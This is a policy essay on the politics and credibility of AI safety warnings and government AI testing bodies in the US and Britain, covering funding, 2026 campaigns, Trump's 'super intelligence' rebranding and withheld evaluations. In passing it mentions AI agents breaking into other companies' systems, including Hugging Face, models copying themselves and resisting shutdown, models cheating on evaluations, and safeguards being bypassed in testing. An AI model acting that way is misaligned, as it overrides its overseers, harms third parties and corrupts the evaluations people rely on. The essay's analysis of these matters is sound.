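Other critics focus on the people who fund AI safety work rather than on the companies. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, used money from Open Philanthropy to pay fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He has given tens of millions of dollars to help elect Democrats and was an early investor in Anthropic.

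Horizon replies that it is nonpartisan and places fellows with offices of both parties. Scientific societies have also funded congressional fellows since the 1970s. Still, a Republican who learned about a Horizon fellow's funding from a newspaper rather than from the fellow would have some reason to feel misled. Peter Daszak created a similar problem when he did not declare a competing interest in the Lancet letter.

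The same source can fund both the warnings and the journalists who cover them. In its article on the October 2025 statement, Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher, which lets readers take that into account.

A related charge is that *effective altruism* is a small group of like-minded people who fund, hire and cite one another. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, and often conclude that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways. Critics can point to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and went to work for the company. They can also cite Sam Bankman-Fried, whose firm invested about $500 million in Anthropic and who was the movement's most famous donor before his conviction for fraud.

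These links to effective altruism are real, so ten warnings from the same network shouldn't count as ten independent opinions. But the links don't explain warnings from outside the network. Bannon and the Pope's adviser on AI are not effective altruists, and Hinton spent most of his career on neural networks with no connection to the movement. Where a worry came from also doesn't affect whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

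Sacks and others also treat Anthropic as a partisan company. Dario Amodei supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and Anthropic later hired several Biden administration officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, who led the government's AI Safety Institute. In October 2025 Amodei replied that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics" and listed the company's work with the Trump administration. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board.

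Hiring former officials after their party loses power is normal in Washington, and most people who had worked on AI in government by early 2025 had done so under Biden. That explains the hires, but Republicans can still infer a political leaning from the staff list. The experiments on scientists' politics suggest that Republicans would trust such a group less, even if it were right. Appointing one Republican director is a start, though critics can easily dismiss it as tokenism.

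### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the regulation debate also put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with support from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress in New York, who had sponsored the state's safety law for frontier AI.

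Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

In these early figures, the pro-industry side started with about six times the amount of Anthropic's gift. This weakens the claim that wealthy alarmists are overwhelming a defenceless industry, although campaign totals leave out philanthropic money for research and fellowships. The figures cover money raised or pledged, so they don't include what each side had spent by November.

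Both networks set up separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans, so the money hasn't tied AI safety to one party. This only partly helps Anthropic's credibility. Voters who see an advertisement against a candidate they favour, and learn that the company behind it also publishes warnings about AI, may well discount the warnings. Brockman paid to oppose a sponsor of AI regulation, yet in November 2026 he co-wrote OpenAI's appeal for limits on superintelligence. These actions aren't strictly contradictory, because he may want national limits and dislike state ones, but few voters will work that out.

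### Warnings from conservatives and religious leaders

Some people who warn about AI have no lab funding or scientific reputation at stake. Bannon and Beck reach audiences that rarely hear from AI researchers, and when they criticize the industry they are disagreeing with a Republican president's policy. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI before release.

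Religious leaders have usually based their warnings on human dignity rather than test results. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because AI posed new challenges to dignity, justice and work, as industrialization had in the time of Leo XIII. Paolo Benanti, his church's adviser on AI, signed the statement on superintelligence. Also in May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders with ties to President Trump, wrote to him that they supported AI that would cure diseases but opposed building machines smarter than people that nobody knew how to control.

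The evangelical letter resembles the messages that worked best in the vaccine experiments, where Republicans responded to Republican politicians. It praised American leadership in AI and came from people Trump knew. An evangelical pastor's warning can also be more independent than another scientist's, because the pastor has no stake in whether an AI safety institute stays open.

But these messengers can't establish the technical facts. A pastor's view on whether a machine should make moral decisions is worth hearing, but a pastor has to rely on other people's evidence about whether a model can escape its operators. The messengers also have different reasons for their concern, so the coalition may split over a detailed bill. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, proposed an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and attacked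 "Big Tech oligarchs". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that his position didn't fit neatly on the left or the right. Bannon could accept much of it, but a Republican senator would find it harder to vote for a Sanders bill than to sign a statement.

### Trump's position and the word "superintelligence"

President Trump gives Republicans their strongest cue on AI safety. After Amodei's September essay, he called concerns about it a "hoax" and said that a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail the country needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that Trump told the UN on 22 September he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in.

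Trump's actions have been more mixed. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Yet in his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The accord and the hotline suggest that Trump does not consider the whole subject a hoax.

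Also on 29 September, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In early November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). On 28 November, in a post prompted by a broadcaster, he wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) pointed out that the agency regulates financial markets and has little or no power over broadcasters.

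The new name makes warnings about AI easy to misunderstand. The people who signed the October 2025 statement used "superintelligence" for a future AI that would outperform the best human minds. Federal documents now use "super intelligence" for a category that includes mail-sorting software. A Republican who hears that scientists want to prohibit superintelligence could reasonably think that they want to prohibit all AI, and that they chose the word to oppose the president. When Trump says he is entirely in favour of super intelligence, he may not be taking a position on what the scientists want to prohibit.

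Pollsters now have the same difficulty, since people asked about "superintelligence" before and after September 2026 may have had different things in mind. People writing a new letter could avoid it by describing what they fear, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down.

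## Government AI bodies through changes of party

A government body can test AI models itself, so its warnings don't have to depend on a company's claims or the fame of the people who sign them. But it works for whoever won the last election. A task force in the US House of Representatives, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart all began in 2023 or early 2024. Both institutes have since passed from one party's government to another's. The task force disbanded shortly before President Trump returned to office, so only its recommendations had to outlast the change.

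### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, launched the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI in February 2024. Like the Office of Technology Assessment's board, it was evenly split, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, chaired it together. The members met more than 100 experts, according to Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024), and published their report on 17 December 2024.

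By its own count, the bipartisan House AI Task Force report contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Iyer and Hendrix quote these figures in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). ANSI's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024) gives 85 recommendations, apparently by mistake.

DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) calls the task force's report "consensus-driven". Consensus is stricter than the majority vote on the technology office's board, because a few members of either party can block a finding. The task force could therefore publish findings that the Pentagon or an industry disliked, but hardly any that embarrassed one of the parties.

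This may be why the report barely covers the worst outcomes. Its chapters run from agriculture to financial services, and none is about catastrophic risk or losing control of AI. The members found little evidence so far for restricting models that anyone can download, and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. They were firmest about weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, with the House Armed Services Committee leading the hearings.

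The task force ended with that Congress in January 2025, so no staff remained to defend or update the report. The report's framing suited the incoming administration well enough. In February, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described its proposals as focused on the global race for leadership in AI.

The recommendations did worst where the parties disagreed. The task force had advised Congress to study existing state and federal rules on AI. Five months later, House Republicans instead voted to block most state rules, but the Senate rejected the measure. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. That same month, House Democrats set up their own AI commission, with Lieu as one of its leaders. The one clear success was the law against publishing intimate images without consent, on which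 the parties hardly disagreed.

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed mandatory testing before release as an option for Congress to consider. An even split between the parties produced a document that both could sign, but it didn't require anyone to act on it.

### The US institute under two presidents

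The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The institute was placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, but the institute remained in place.

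In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said the center would keep commercial AI secure.

| | Under Biden | Under Trump |
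|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Address risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Be industry's main contact in government, test for "demonstrable risks" and assess foreign AI |
| Leadership | One director for about a year | In 2026, one director for four days, another for three months, then an acting head |
| Budget | About $10 million | $10 million a year |
| Agreements on testing | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two on new terms, plus Google, Microsoft and xAI |
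| Published evaluations | Reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models, written with the British institute | Mainly reports on Chinese models |

The current mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks. The center's listed tasks also include looking for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Guarding against foreign regulation is advocacy, which is an odd task to combine with testing.

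In one respect the center did better under Trump, because it gained access to more companies' models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often provided versions with weakened or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do once someone gets past its refusals.

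The public saw few of those results. The original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so the lack of disclosure dates partly from the Biden administration. In May 2026 the Commerce Department also removed the web page about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

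The center has struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as director. Transformer reports that people attribute his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that make them. Once a party regards one of those companies as an opponent, hiring from it becomes political, regardless of the candidate's own views.

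### The 2026 executive order on testing

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June set the period of early government access at 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

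The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
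4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure.

Trump also specified that the order should not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

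The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. They must consult NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention CAISI, the only civilian office that already had testing agreements with the five companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on CAISI's evaluations, which it traced to the Biden administration.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Trump's order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble ones in the Biden order he had rescinded. It also saw a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. Both administrations thus supported testing models before release, but their officials gave different reasons for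 it.

### The pause in publication

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the models and how much the public sees.

The first prominent objection came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. In a June letter, he asked the White House's cyber and science directors to let the center publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His office also praised the center for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. In August, lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

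The center still publishes some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported pause. The center also still publishes on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on draft guidance about *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without one. The center can apparently publish advice on how to test any model and unwelcome findings about Chinese companies, but it seems unable to publish unwelcome findings about American models, which Congress can regulate most directly.

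The testing process is also secret. Officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews on time in August, but leading AI companies had not seen the details before a White House briefing, according to Semafor. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In November the administration declined to release key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement two months earlier, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

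There are decent reasons to keep methods and sensitive details secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help a criminal, and a company might stop sharing unreleased models if the results became public. These reasons don't justify withholding the main result for a model that is already on sale.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge what the government does with its evidence. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That may have been a sensible response to a dangerous model, but the administration also dislikes Anthropic. Without published results, a Democrat can't tell whether the danger or the dislike explains the decision.

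By November the center had been renamed again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). Officials take the term fairly seriously. Even when a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026). A testing office that changes its name to match the president's vocabulary will find it harder to persuade Democrats that its results are independent.

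Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared that officials would soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but Bimber's point about experts with a single boss suggests the critics are right to worry about credibility.

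The administration has since asked people even closer to the president to assess AI's risks. In October it put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Trump has also asked his science and technology council, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on risks.

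### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Meyer (2025) recalled in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute's founding concerns included chemical and biological weapons and losing control of a superintelligent AI. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns and excluded bias and freedom of speech. He told Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected what the institute had always focused on. Three days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about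 AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Kyle may have chosen the name with the US government in mind as well as British voters.

Critics thought the change went beyond the name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned" about the loss of work on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute objected to a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory because it thought frontier AI itself posed security risks in military use.

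The British institute nevertheless gave up less than its American counterpart. It still studies loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered cyber and biological capabilities, models' ability to copy themselves, and even some social effects, such as political persuasion. The institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, which was unwelcome news for the companies that voluntarily let it test their models. The institute also has about eight times the American center's budget.

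Publishing such a finding carries little political risk for a British minister, because most of the companies are American. A finding against the government's own plans would be a harder test. The institute belongs to a department that wants AI to make Britain richer, and Meyer reports that around the time the institute was renamed, Britain signed a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services. If the institute found a serious fault in Anthropic's models, it would embarrass its own minister.

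Its survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Conservatives had founded it and Labour did not object to its purpose, so nobody had to be persuaded to keep it. The American center, by contrast, survived under a government that was hostile to much of its predecessor's work on AI.

### Why measurement and security lasted

Within four months, the two governments removed the word "safety" from the names of both institutes. The international network of AI safety institutes has also changed its name, and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The testing continued under the new names. When Lutnick announced the first renaming, MacKenzie judged in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing, and credited support from both parties.

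Measurement is easier to accept because it requires less agreement. A Republican and a Democrat can both believe that a model completed 30 of 50 hacking tasks and still disagree about whether to regulate it. Both can use the number for national security purposes. Budd wanted the center's reports partly because they help the United States compete with China, which gave him a reason to defend an office that Biden had founded. The technology office had few defenders of that kind in 1995.

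"Safety", by contrast, had come to include social harms such as bias, and Lutnick's remark about censorship shows how some Republicans understood the word. Deciding whether a model is biased requires a view of what fair treatment is, and the parties disagree about that.

One objection is that the institutes survived by leaving out disputed risks. Carvao (2025) argued that the American renaming marked a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. The phrase "demonstrable risks" gives this objection some force, because a warning is most useful before anyone can demonstrate the harm. Until the summer of 2026, few people could point to an AI agent that had broken into another company's systems on its own initiative, and a center that read its mission strictly could have put off studying the problem until it happened.

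Defenders can reply that an institute can't measure anything if a new government closes it, and that other offices can work on bias, as Kyle said his department would. An institute can also take up a disputed risk again by treating it as a question of measurement. The center has written about models that cheat on evaluations, and NIST's recent publications include practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Both topics bear directly on whether people can control AI, but neither publication uses the word "safety". This approach works less well for bias, because people disagree about how to define it as well as how much of it there is.

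The reply is convincing for the British institute, which narrowed its remit and went on publishing. It is much less convincing for the American center, which accepted a narrower mission in June 2025 but still had to pause its reports a year later. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that nobody should have to accept AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection could apply to the center's unpublished evaluations.

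Choosing its subject carefully couldn't protect the center, because the administration controlled its name, director and reports, and the opposition had no vote on any of them. The next change of party could be harder for the center than the last, since Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. A Democratic president would inherit a testing office whose staff had reported to Trump's White House, and dozens of evaluations that Democrats had never been able to read.
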